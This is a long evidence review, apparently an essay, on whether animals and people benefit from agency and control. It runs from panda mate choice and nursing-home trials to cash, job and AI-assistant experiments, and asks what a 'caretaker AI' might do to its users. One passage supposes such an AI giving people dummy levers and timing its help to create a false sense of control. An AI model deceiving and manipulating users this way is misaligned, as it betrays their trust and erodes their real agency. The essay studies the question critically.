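Captive breeding programmes often give an animal a single mate, chosen to avoid inbreeding. *Free mate choice enhances conservation breeding in the endangered giant panda* (Martin-Wintle, Shepherdson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the animals' own preferences matter. At a breeding centre in Sichuan, the researchers housed each panda between two potential mates, with barred windows through which neighbours could interact. They scored which neighbour each panda preferred, then compared the outcomes of different pairings.

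When neither panda preferred the other, none of the pairs mated successfully. When both pandas preferred each other, as many as 80% mated successfully and 75% produced cubs. Pairs with a preference on only one side fell in between. The male's preference mattered about as much as the female's, which surprised the researchers because people usually think of females as the choosy sex.

Some of this difference may have other causes. The males in mutually preferred pairs were heavier than those in pairs without any preference, and heavier males were generally more successful. Males also mated successfully 90% of the time with females they had already had cubs with, compared with 43% of the time with other females. Martin-Wintle and colleagues suggest those earlier cubs might also have resulted from a preference. They don't know why preferred partners do better, but think compatible behaviour and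 genes could both contribute.

The experiment varied whether pandas got the partner they preferred, but people arranged the pairings after researchers recorded the pandas' preferences. This is a bigger problem for the argument about agency, because the results don't test whether choosing is good for the panda in itself. They are strong evidence that a caretaker shouldn't ignore preferences, but they show only the indirect benefit of agency that Browning and Veit describe.

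Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Combined urine metabolomics and 16S rDNA sequencing analyses reveals physiological mechanism* that, in their experience, 90% of cases of poor natural breeding in captive pandas result from the lack of free mate choice. They suspect that long confinement and failed mate selection frustrate the animals, but acknowledge that direct evidence is lacking. Their study compared the urine of six pandas that had bred naturally with that of six that hadn't. It didn't vary how much choice the pandas had, so it can't provide that evidence.

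Artificial insemination doesn't require the pandas to cooperate, and it works much less well than natural mating. Feng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolomic Analysis of Environmental Biomarkers Reveals Markers of Mate Preference*, cite an analysis of 300 attempts in which natural mating had a 60.7% chance of producing offspring, compared with 19.5% for insemination. Factors other than agency could explain this gap. Freezing can damage the DNA in semen, and a female panda is fertile for only about 48 hours a year, which makes insemination hard to time.

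In *Environmentally Enriched Male Mink Gain More Copulations than Stereotypic, Barren-Reared Competitors*, Díez-León and colleagues (2013) let male mink from enriched and barren cages compete for females. The enriched males mated more often. They also showed less stereotypy, which may help explain their success.

The male mink in barren cages had food and shelter but still mated less successfully than those in enriched cages. But the enriched cages gave males more space and more to do, as well as more to control, so the extra exercise or variety might have helped them even without control. A yoked design would be hard to use here, because experimenters can't give one mink the same swim that another chose to take.

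### Working for food that is free

Contrafreeloading, or working for food that is also available free, is one of the main reasons to think that animals value doing things as well as having things. The Refinement Database, a catalogue of research on laboratory animals, describes a 1969 study by Neuringer in which pigeons pecked a disc to get grain while identical grain was available free. Rats also pressed a lever for pellets when free pellets were present.

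The effect depends on what else the animal has had to do. In *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, Coburn and Tarte (1976) raised eight rats in enriched or barren surroundings for 39 days. The rats then lived for 25 or 30 days in chambers where they could eat free pellets or press a bar to get pellets. Rats from barren surroundings quickly learned to press the bar and went on preferring to get their food that way, while rats from enriched surroundings hardly pressed it at all.

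Perhaps pressing a bar is worth the effort only to an animal that is short of stimulation. Such an animal would value having something to do, and earning its food would be one way to get it. Coburn and Tarte thought that the rats from barren surroundings learned more quickly because they were more active. On either explanation, contrafreeloading doesn't show that animals want to provide for themselves. Similarly, a person might be glad to stop doing her tax return if she had a choir and a vegetable garden, but miss it if she had nothing else to do.

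Coburn and Tarte also took the free food away at the end, which was in effect a withdrawal test. The rats from enriched surroundings still didn't press the bar. They had lived beside it for weeks, but with free food they had never needed to learn what it did. This looks like the harm that the lost-capacity claim describes, except that these rats had never gained the ability in the first place. But the rats from barren surroundings had the same free food and did learn, so free provision alone didn't prevent learning. The sample was also very small.

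### Reviews of choice and enrichment

Choice has become a common idea in animal welfare science, but few experiments have tested its effects. In *The voice of choice*, Rust, Clegg and Fernandez (2024) searched three databases and found 13 studies that offered animals at least two options at once and compared this with a condition without choice. Most reported that choice improved the animals' behaviour or physiology, but a couple had unclear or neutral results. The full evidence may be less favourable, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

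Thirteen studies across zoos, farms and laboratories are a small basis for a general rule. Littlewood's view that any welfare above neutral must come from choice, control and challenge goes well beyond what they show.

Several of the best-known choice experiments gave animals access to another area. Kurtycz reports that pandas with access to a room away from the public were less agitated and had lower cortisol, even when they stayed outside. They used the room a third of the time. Goats and sheep in a petting zoo behaved better when they could retreat from visitors. But this access also gives an animal more space and a way to avoid people, so these experiments isolate the value of choice less well than a yoked design isolates the value of control.

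Researchers also have some freedom to decide what counts as an improvement. Kurtycz and her colleagues gave chimpanzees and gorillas the option of going outdoors. The chimpanzees groomed one another more, which the researchers took as a good sign. The gorillas' social behaviour didn't change, but they became less active, and the researchers interpreted that as calm. Both readings are reasonable, but a prediction made before the experiment would be more convincing.

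There are many more studies of enrichment in general. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, analysed 172 articles, which between them tested 248 enrichment protocols on 55 species. They gave each outcome a score of 1 if the animals' welfare improved, −1 if it got worse and 0 if there was no clear change. A protocol's overall score is the average of its n outcomes:

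E = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The average score across species was 0.22. For comparison, a protocol that reduced abnormal behaviour and increased friendly contact, but left activity unchanged and increased aggression, would score 0.25. The scale ignores the size of each change and counts unreported results as zero, so enrichment may do more good than the average score indicates. But enrichment does not always improve welfare. The same feeding devices reduced stereotypy in brown lemurs and increased it in Mona monkeys. Recordings of rainforest sounds had good, mixed or no effects on gorillas, depending on where they lived.

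Training, in which a person teaches an animal to do something, usually on command, had the highest scores of any type of enrichment. Other friendly contact with people had the lowest, so human attention alone probably doesn't explain why training works. That comparison is weak, however, because very few of the protocols tested friendly contact without training. Training also gives the animal a skill to learn and a reliable connection between what it does and what happens, although the trainer chooses the goal. If the skill and the connection explain the high scores, an animal may get much of the benefit of control from pursuing somebody else's aims, and a person might too.

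*Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* (Ratuski and Weary, 2022) describes neuroscientists who trained rats to drive a small car and noticed that the training itself seemed to enrich the rats' lives. Driving isn't natural for a rat, so this also counts against the idea that captive animals benefit only from behaviour they would perform in the wild.

Much of what researchers call enrichment has little to do with control. Ratuski and Weary examined 29 earlier reviews and found that only three listed choice or control among the goals of enrichment. One manufacturer sold a mouse cage as enriched because it had a dent in one corner. A failure of enrichment is therefore weak evidence against the value of control, and any benefits of enrichment may come from something else.

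### From months in a cage to a human life

The lever experiments lasted from a few weeks to several months, but a person might live with a caretaker AI for fifty years. In that time she might adapt and find other things to do, or small losses might add up, and we can't tell which from an experiment with infant monkeys. Most of these animals were also young, and control may matter more while an animal is still learning how the world works than it does later.

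The amount of control at stake also differs. A lever that delivers food may be most of what a rat in a bare cage can control, but someone who hands her shopping and email to an AI still decides whom to see and what to read. She resembles the yoked rat only if the AI takes over nearly everything. She also agreed to the arrangement and understands it, while a yoked rat can't know why its lever doesn't work.

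In a closer test, animals would run their own lives for a long time before experimenters gradually took over their tasks and later gave them back. That would show whether the animals lost abilities and whether they recovered. It would still leave out consent, which is one reason experiments that gave nursing-home residents more control are useful.

The details of the rat research may not carry over to people. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (2025) reports an experiment on people with and without control over something unpleasant. Control protected women against a rise in negative feelings but didn't protect men, the opposite of the pattern in rats. The researchers suggest that the men were less distressed by having no control, perhaps because they overestimated how much they had.

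Believing they have control may be enough to protect people from felt harm. Kurtycz cites evidence that people benefit psychologically from thinking they are in control, even when they aren't, and the rats with stimulated brains were protected without any control at all. A caretaker AI could exploit this by giving people levers that do nothing and timing its help to follow each pull. Its users might feel as well as people who run their own lives, but they would have no real control, which would be a loss if agency is part of wellbeing.

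We learn even less about domination from yoked experiments. The experimenter can disconnect the working lever at any time, so the rat that has it is as much in the experimenter's power as the rat without one.

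## Trials with people: nursing homes, paid work and cash

A nursing home is closer to life with a caretaker AI than a rat's cage is. Staff cook, clean and hand out medicine, and most residents understand the arrangement. In the 1970s psychologists suspected that some of the residents' frailty came from having nothing left to decide, so they ran trials that kept the care the same and changed the residents' part in it. Economists have since run larger trials with jobs and money. Most of these studies measured how people felt and only a few tested what people could still do, so they are mainly evidence about felt harm.

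### Nursing homes

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known of these trials and reported it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). At separate meetings in a Connecticut home, the administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, but stressed to second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. The fourth-floor residents could choose a plant to look after and which night to watch a film. The second-floor residents also got a plant and a film, but nurses watered the plants and staff chose the night. Afterwards the fourth-floor residents were more alert, took part in more activities and had a greater sense of wellbeing.

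Both floors received much the same things, so the trial resembles a yoked design. But Langer and Rodin assigned one whole floor to each treatment. If the fourth floor had kinder nurses or more sunshine, its residents might have improved anyway, and recruiting more people on the same floors wouldn't have ruled this out. The sample was also small. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, 45 residents responded, about half of those eligible.

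Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer found that nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more highly. They also reported that 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of 44 in the comparison group. They had miscalculated the strength of this now-famous result, which people often retell as proof that caring for a plant lengthens life. Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* quotes the correction they published the next year, which lowered the z-score (how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce) from 3.14 to 1.73. If the treatment did nothing, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

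A trial of 91 people could easily miss a real effect on mortality, so the result is inconclusive, and Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect. Few readers have heard about the correction. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that the psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. Coyne also thinks that changes in everyday health habits could explain why residents with plants or pets do better. Watering a plant means getting up to fetch water, and that bit of exercise might help a resident whether or not she feels in charge.

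Richard Schulz (1976) used a stronger design, because he assigned people to groups individually. Students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. Some residents decided when the student came and for how long. Others got the same pattern of visits and were told about them in advance, but had no say in them. A third group got surprise visits, and a fourth got none. The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew when to expect them did equally well, and both groups ended up healthier, more active and happier than the residents who got surprise visits or none.

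Schulz's result is some evidence against the idea that people need control. A caretaker AI could easily tell its user what would happen and when without letting her decide any of it, and the result suggests she might feel no worse than if she had decided. But the study had only 40 participants, about ten in each group, so it could have missed a moderate advantage of control over advance notice.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the visits ended. The two groups that had benefited declined steeply in health and zest for life, while the other two stayed about the same. The residents' control had depended on the students and ended when they left. Langer and Rodin had instead told people that they could run their own lives, which they could still do after the researchers left. This difference would explain why one benefit lasted and the other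 reversed, but both follow-ups included so few people that chance might explain it too. If the reversal was real, giving people control and then removing it may be worse than never giving it. A trial that temporarily hands tasks back to an AI's users could carry the same risk.

Only one of these nursing-home experiments directly tested for lost capacity. Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published it in 1982, and a blog reposted the abstract as *induced disability in nursing home* (2018). They randomly assigned 72 residents, average age 78, to three groups. One group had four training sessions on a simple jigsaw puzzle with a lot of help from the trainer, another had four sessions with encouragement but hardly any help, and the third had no sessions. All the residents did the puzzle alone at the start and end of the experiment. Those who had been helped did worse at the end than those who had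 mainly been encouraged.

The helpers were kind and the residents presumably finished more of the puzzle while they had help, so this is a small version of the problem with a caretaker AI. One explanation is that help taught the residents to think of themselves as incapable. A simpler one is that the encouraged residents had four sessions of practice and the helped residents had much less. The difference matters for theory, but less for the person being helped, who misses the practice either way. An important limitation is that the task was new to the residents. The experiment shows how help can stop someone from learning a puzzle, but it is little evidence of whether help would make her forget how to cook.

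### The same money, with and without a job

Unlike nursing home residents, refugees in the Rohingya camps in Bangladesh are mostly young and able to work, but the law forbids them to take formal jobs, and they live largely on rations. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial there with 745 people aged 18 to 45, 78% of whom screened positive for depression at the start.

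The researchers randomly assigned blocks of the camps to three conditions for eight weeks:

- In the work group, people earned 150 taka a day for about three days a week. Four times a day they walked round their block and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.
- In the cash group, people received the same 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering a five-minute survey.
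- In the control group, people answered the same survey for 50 taka.

Hussam and colleagues estimate that the money at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week. Cash alone raised an index of psychological and social wellbeing by only 0.06 points compared with the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while work raised it by 0.21 points. Depression fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the work group, nearly as much as the initial gap in depression between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who hadn't. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, although the job required neither reading nor sums.

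People might have told the researchers what they thought an employer wanted to hear, but many also chose work over money. At the end, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week at various wages, and about 70% were willing to work it for nothing. Hussam and colleagues report that 66% would give up cash payments to go on working for free, though the step-by-step figures in their working paper imply about 55%. By either estimate, over half of these very poor people turned down roughly the average refugee's savings to keep a part-time clerical job for a week.

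Hussam and colleagues tested several ways the job might have helped the workers and found little evidence for most of them. Workers who got a calendar with all their workdays marked in advance had no better wellbeing than those who learned their schedule week by week. A certificate that might help with future jobs made no difference either. The workers talked to slightly more people, but mainly on days when they weren't working. Those who had been most idle before didn't gain more than the others, which counts against relief from boredom as the explanation. The work itself did seem to matter, because a worker's wellbeing fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation with each day since her last shift.

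The best clue came from asking participants to score their own value to their family, with 10 being the person who brings it the most value. Work raised men's scores and cash seemed to lower them, while either one raised women's scores. Cash also increased women's sense that they should have a say in household decisions and made them less tolerant of violence from their husbands. The cash may have reminded men of a role they had lost and given women power they hadn't had before. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because they split the sample into smaller groups.

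This isn't quite evidence that people need agency, because the workers didn't choose the task or set the timetable. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized something similar for themselves, but hadn't. Like the zoo animals that benefit from training, they gained from pursuing a goal that someone else had set. Before the work, they may have lacked a role that other people recognized.

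It's also not evidence that provision makes people feel worse. On average the cash group did no worse than the control group, and both the cash group and the workers became more satisfied with their lives. Likewise, unearned treats did the infant monkeys no harm.

Two meta-analyses summarized by Hussam and colleagues suggest that cash usually improves mental health in poorer countries, but only slightly. Doubling people's consumption improved mental health by 0.12 standard deviations in one analysis, and a transfer worth $1,000 had the same effect in the other.

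### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Hussam and colleagues call their trial a proof of concept and warn against applying it to other places. A second trial took place in a rich country, in the Austrian town of Marienthal. The town's only factory had closed during the Great Depression, and a team of researchers that included Marie Jahoda had gone to live among the unemployed. They found that people with unlimited free time did less with it. One woman told them that she missed the factory for more than its wages, and that "alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

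Ninety years later, the public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the programme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. On average, the first 62 participants had spent more than four of the previous ten years unemployed. The researchers paired people with similar backgrounds and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. Most of the jobs were at a new social enterprise, where people restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly neighbours or refurbished the local museum. Participants could propose projects, and nobody lost benefits for refusing a job.

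When only the first group had started work, its members scored 0.73 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58 for those still waiting. They also scored higher on an index of what Jahoda thought work provides besides pay, such as structure to the day and recognition from others. Anxiety, depression and social status showed no clear change. A year later, participants were still doing better than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, although only 30% of the people in those towns answered the survey.

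The jobs gave these people more of a say than the camp work did, which makes the programme a closer test of agency. But the jobs also raised their incomes from €888 to €1,280 a month. Some of the gain in wellbeing probably came from having more money, and Kasy and Lehner's design can't show how much. The part of the index that measures financial strain improved most clearly. The separate scores for a structured day, a shared purpose and contact with others rose too, but by amounts that could be chance in a survey with 43 respondents.

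The promise of a job may also have helped. Before they started work, members of the second group rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the comparison towns did. They had just begun training, so they may have been responding to the training or to the prospect of working again.

### People who were happier with less to do

If losing work does so much harm, lottery winners and pensioners should be unhappy. Psychologists used to think that winning the lottery made people no happier. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues found no significant difference in happiness between 22 lottery winners and 22 other people, but their sample was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from winning.

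Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) had far better data. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and compared people who had the same chance of winning a given prize. Those who won large sums were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The effect was modest, about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000 won. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller and might have been zero.

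Most of the Swedish lottery winners kept working. Related research on the same lotteries found that they cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, mainly by working somewhat less. Their satisfaction is good evidence that unearned wealth needn't spoil a life, but we can't tell from it how they would have felt if they had given up everything they used to do.

Guaranteed-income trials have mostly found the same modest drop in effort, with mixed results for wellbeing. In the largest recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recipients worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They were less stressed in the first year, but not in the second. They were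 no more likely to find better jobs, and the researchers found neither serious harm nor lasting gains in their wellbeing.

A smaller German trial had better results. A little over a hundred single people between 21 and 40 who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as many hours as the comparison group and reported greater life satisfaction and better mental health. Most already had jobs, so the money gave them security without changing their working lives.

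Finland's experiment of 2017 and 2018 may be the most relevant, because it changed the terms of the help much more than the amount. It replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 jobless people with an unconditional payment of €560 a month. They didn't have to report to officials or prove they were looking for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. In a later survey, they rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for people on ordinary benefits. They also worked slightly more.

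This is one of the few trials that touch on domination. People on ordinary benefits depend on an official who can cut their payments, and the basic income recipients didn't. If that explains the difference, unconditional help may feel better than the same help from someone who could take it away. But the recipients could also earn more by working, and most people in both groups didn't answer the survey. Those who got the basic income were more likely to answer, perhaps because they were pleased with it.

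Retirement is the closest millions of people come to having their needs met without working for them. Comparing pensioners with workers would be misleading, since poor health makes many people retire. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov (2018) avoided this problem by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions, when the chance of retiring jumps without a sudden change in health. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction, mental health and people's ratings of their own health.

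Retirement may still reduce people's mental ability. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries, and found that people in their early sixties remembered fewer words from a list in countries where pension rules encouraged them to stop work early. They called this "mental retirement". If they're right, pensioners can be happier but less sharp. However, the countries also differ in schooling and health, which could explain some of the gap. A later American study by Norma Coe and colleagues used employers' early-retirement offers instead of national pension rules, and found no harm to the thinking of office workers and perhaps a benefit for manual workers.

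Another finding about retirement suggests a different reading of Marienthal. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used a long-running German survey to follow unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their life satisfaction rose markedly when they could call themselves retired, even though they still had no job and their incomes and daily lives hardly changed. People who went straight from a job into retirement were about as satisfied as before.

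The researchers' explanation is that society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to work. An unemployed man fails to meet that expectation until he retires. This fits the results for the men in the refugee camp, who felt less valuable to their families when they were given cash and more valuable when they earned it. If much of the pain of being out of work is shame, it might fade in a world where AI did nearly everyone's job and no one looked down on people for not working.

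### What people pay to keep a decision

These trials measured how people felt about their lives. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) used a laboratory game to try to measure how much people value deciding for themselves, apart from anything they gain by it. One player could choose a project and how hard to work at it, or hand both decisions to a second player. More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost money. The first player had to state the minimum effort she would require from the second player before handing over the decisions.

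Her answer shows where she is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option is then a gamble with known chances and payoffs. Later in the session, she saw the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or lose, and said what sure sum she would accept in place of each. Call that sum C. The value she puts on the decision itself is

C(gamble if she hands over) − C(gamble if she keeps the decision).

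A participant who cared only about money would place no value on making the decision herself. If a participant values the lottery behind her own choice at 100 points, but would hand over the decision only for a lottery worth at least 117, she values deciding for herself at 17 points, or 17%. The average in the experiment was about 17%, and a large majority of participants put some positive value on keeping the decision.

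David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) found a similar premium in a simpler game, in which people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. This resembles contrafreeloading, in which an animal works for food it could have free, except that these people gave up money to be the ones who decide.

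A premium of 17% is noticeable, but it would stop people from handing over only a few decisions to an AI. The woman in the paperwork example got 80% of it right, and the AI got 95% right, an improvement of 19%. If she were like the average participant, she would hand the paperwork over, but she would keep it if the AI got only 93% right. As AI systems improve, people could value their own decisions as much as they do now and still give up nearly all of them, one at a time.

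The experiment has limits as evidence about wellbeing. People sometimes pay for things that don't make them happier, and a hedonist would say that this is one of them. It's better evidence on a desire theory, because it shows that people want to decide for themselves as well as to get what deciding brings. The other player also had interests of his own, and participants may have disliked being at his mercy. The game didn't test whether people would resist a caretaker AI less if it had no interests of its own, or resent it more because it isn't human.

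### When provision helps and when it harms

Most of the people who gained from being provided for were freed from a hardship or an unwelcome duty, and then decided for themselves what to do next. This is true of the Swedish winners, the Germans with their monthly payments and the Americans who were old enough to retire. A caretaker AI that paid a worried family's bills, or did a job that someone hated, would probably do them good for the same reason.

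But all of these people received money, and people with money still have to do most of the work of living themselves. A lottery winner still has to choose a house, furnish it and deal with builders, whereas a caretaker AI would do those things too. The cash trials are therefore good evidence about relieving material need, but much weaker evidence about being looked after. The small, old nursing-home trials are still the closest evidence on that.

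Provision did less for people who had lost a role and couldn't find another. The refugees couldn't legally take formal jobs, and the unemployed of Marienthal had gone at least nine months without finding lasting work. A modest job improved the refugees' lives in ways that money from the same source didn't. A modest job also improved lives in Marienthal, probably in ways that the money alone didn't. A pensioner has usually lost a role too, but she has had time to prepare, and she may have grandchildren to mind or a club to run. If an AI did these things instead, her retirement would be more like long-term unemployment, and the high average wellbeing of today's pensioners would be a poor guide to hers.

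These studies mainly leave open whether the harm comes from shame or from uselessness. If it's shame, people might adapt well once everyone was in the same position, as the jobless Germans did when they reached pension age. If people need to be useful to somebody, universal provision would make things worse, because fewer people would need anything. A trial could help separate the two by giving everyone the same generous help, telling them all that no work was expected, and leaving half of them with one task that other people really depended on. If that half were no happier than the rest after a year or two, the case for felt harm would be a good deal weaker.

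## Randomised experiments with AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI assistants on 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid about half, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for fourteen days, and the rest to give them up for one day. Few of the participants relied on ChatGPT for company. Most (84%) used it mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

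### Two weeks without AI

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would show whether they had switched to a phone. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the ban.

The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the gap in daily contact widened as the ban went on. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. But only 8% of written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42% reported little or no change in social life. The ban had no clear effect on how long people worked.

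It had no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing either. The experiment therefore provides evidence of a narrow kind of felt harm, which loss of company explains better than loss of agency. In self-determination theory, the need affected was mainly relatedness.

A result from the follow-up, two weeks after the ban ended, is more relevant to agency. The fourteen-day group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the other group on both competence and autonomy. Neither difference was significant at the end of the ban, when the group had just spent two weeks without AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such changes may take longer to develop. Perhaps people were also proud of having managed without AI, in which case the benefit came from completing a challenge and might not last. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less at the follow-up, but the usage records that some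 of them shared showed no clear difference.

More people dropped out of the one-day group, which had less money at stake: 74% completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group. Only 71% of all participants answered the follow-up. If lonely people were more willing to keep filling in surveys for very little money, the one-day group would have looked lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results for the end of the ban when they adjusted for dropouts, but they could adjust only for traits they had measured.

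They also tested many outcomes. If the ban had no effect, a fall in loneliness as large as the one during the ban would occur about 3% of the time. They had registered loneliness and mood as separate predictions and didn't correct for testing both. A simple correction would raise the figure to just under 6%. They did correct the follow-up results, where the evidence was fairly good for competence and borderline for autonomy.

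The payments are a further complication, because people earned $80 for fourteen days without AI and only $5.71 for one day. The extra money apparently didn't cheer them up, since their mood didn't improve. But the study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed those who depend on AI most. The participants stopped easily, which suggests that ChatGPT had little power over them and is some evidence against domination.

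### What people can do when the help stops

Several other experiments were withdrawal tests, which bear on lost capacity. The same method could help to monitor a caretaker AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to PsyPost, it ran over four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, a second used a version with input from teachers that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chat did 48% better than the textbook group during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Pupils with the hints did 127% better than the textbook group during practice and about the same in the exam.

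Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. A caretaker AI that asked its users whether they were still learning might therefore get a misleading answer.

Pupils got better practice marks with the hints than with the ordinary chat, so an AI that maximised those marks would have chosen the less harmful version. This counts against the worry about measured welfare. In the paperwork example, by contrast, doing the task for someone always scored higher than helping her. The results may differ because GPT-4 made mistakes that pupils copied. An AI that was nearly always right would probably score at least as well by giving answers as by giving hints.

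Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with a code library that was new to them. Half were allowed to use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs outright. That half didn't finish significantly sooner, and they scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on a quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the other half had run into more errors and had to fix them. Both halves said they enjoyed the task, so a survey of enjoyment wouldn't have shown that one half had learned less.

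*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three trials of GPT-5 assistance with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through twelve practice problems on fractions with or without the AI, then did three more alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the AI. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone before the AI became available, and the gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. The third trial tested reading comprehension, and AI users scored 76%, against 89% for the others.

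Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found weaker signs of harm. They had 124 adults solve puzzles that required putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some could give up a few points to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object went. Afterwards, all the groups were faster than at the start. People who never had the AI improved by about 2 correct objects a minute, and the group that lost the fewest points per reveal improved by 1.3. That difference could easily be chance, and the groups ended up equally accurate.

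Most of these people learned less than they would have without AI, but they didn't lose a skill they already had. The same is true of the nursing-home residents who got too much help with a jigsaw. The main exception is fractions, which most adults learned at school, but people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The experiments therefore support a limited version of the lost-capacity claim, which is that people can end up less able to do a task alone if an AI does it for them while they are learning it.

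Secret use of AI could distort results like these. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of participants used AI despite strict warnings not to. Using it during the final test could make the harm look smaller if people in the AI group did it, or larger if people in the comparison group did. For their main study, Shen and Tamkin switched to another platform and watched recordings of people's screens, whereas the fraction trials only asked people not to use AI.

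### Giving up sooner and getting bored

People who had used AI in the fraction and reading trials also skipped more of the final problems. The skip rates were 20% with AI and 11% without in the first trial, and 8% and 1% in the third. In the second, the better-designed of the two fraction trials, they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort. It also suggests that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. But these participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping problems. Someone who has just watched an AI solve a fraction in a second may reasonably see little point in doing the next one by hand, but might still try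 hard at something that mattered to them.

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments on motivation that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran with about 3,500 people. Some people used ChatGPT for a task such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, then did a different task alone. Others did both tasks alone. Those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, and a 20% rise in boredom. Shen and Tamkin add that ChatGPT improved people's work, but the improvement didn't carry over to the tasks they did alone.

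The researchers think that people became disconnected from the work because they felt less in charge of what they produced with ChatGPT. However, the boredom came when people worked alone, with full charge of the result. A simpler explanation is contrast, since writing an email alone is duller just after an AI has made a similar job easy. If so, these experiments show a downside of taking AI away, which someone whose caretaker AI never left wouldn't feel.

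Contrast would also complicate any withdrawal test. A user who felt bored on her first day without AI might feel differently once she got used to going without it. The people who gave up AI for two weeks were not in a worse mood overall, which suggests that any such boredom was slight or soon passed.

### When AI made people more capable

AI help can also leave people better at working alone. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI, and nearly all who did used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. A week later, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 5 percentage points higher on a test than the others, who got about half the questions right. They also wrote clearer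 and more relevant essays. They had enjoyed the learning more, too, which is evidence that access to AI did not make them feel worse.

Some of the benefit in the first session may have come from cheating. Students with access to AI were about 13 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that day's test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the gain.

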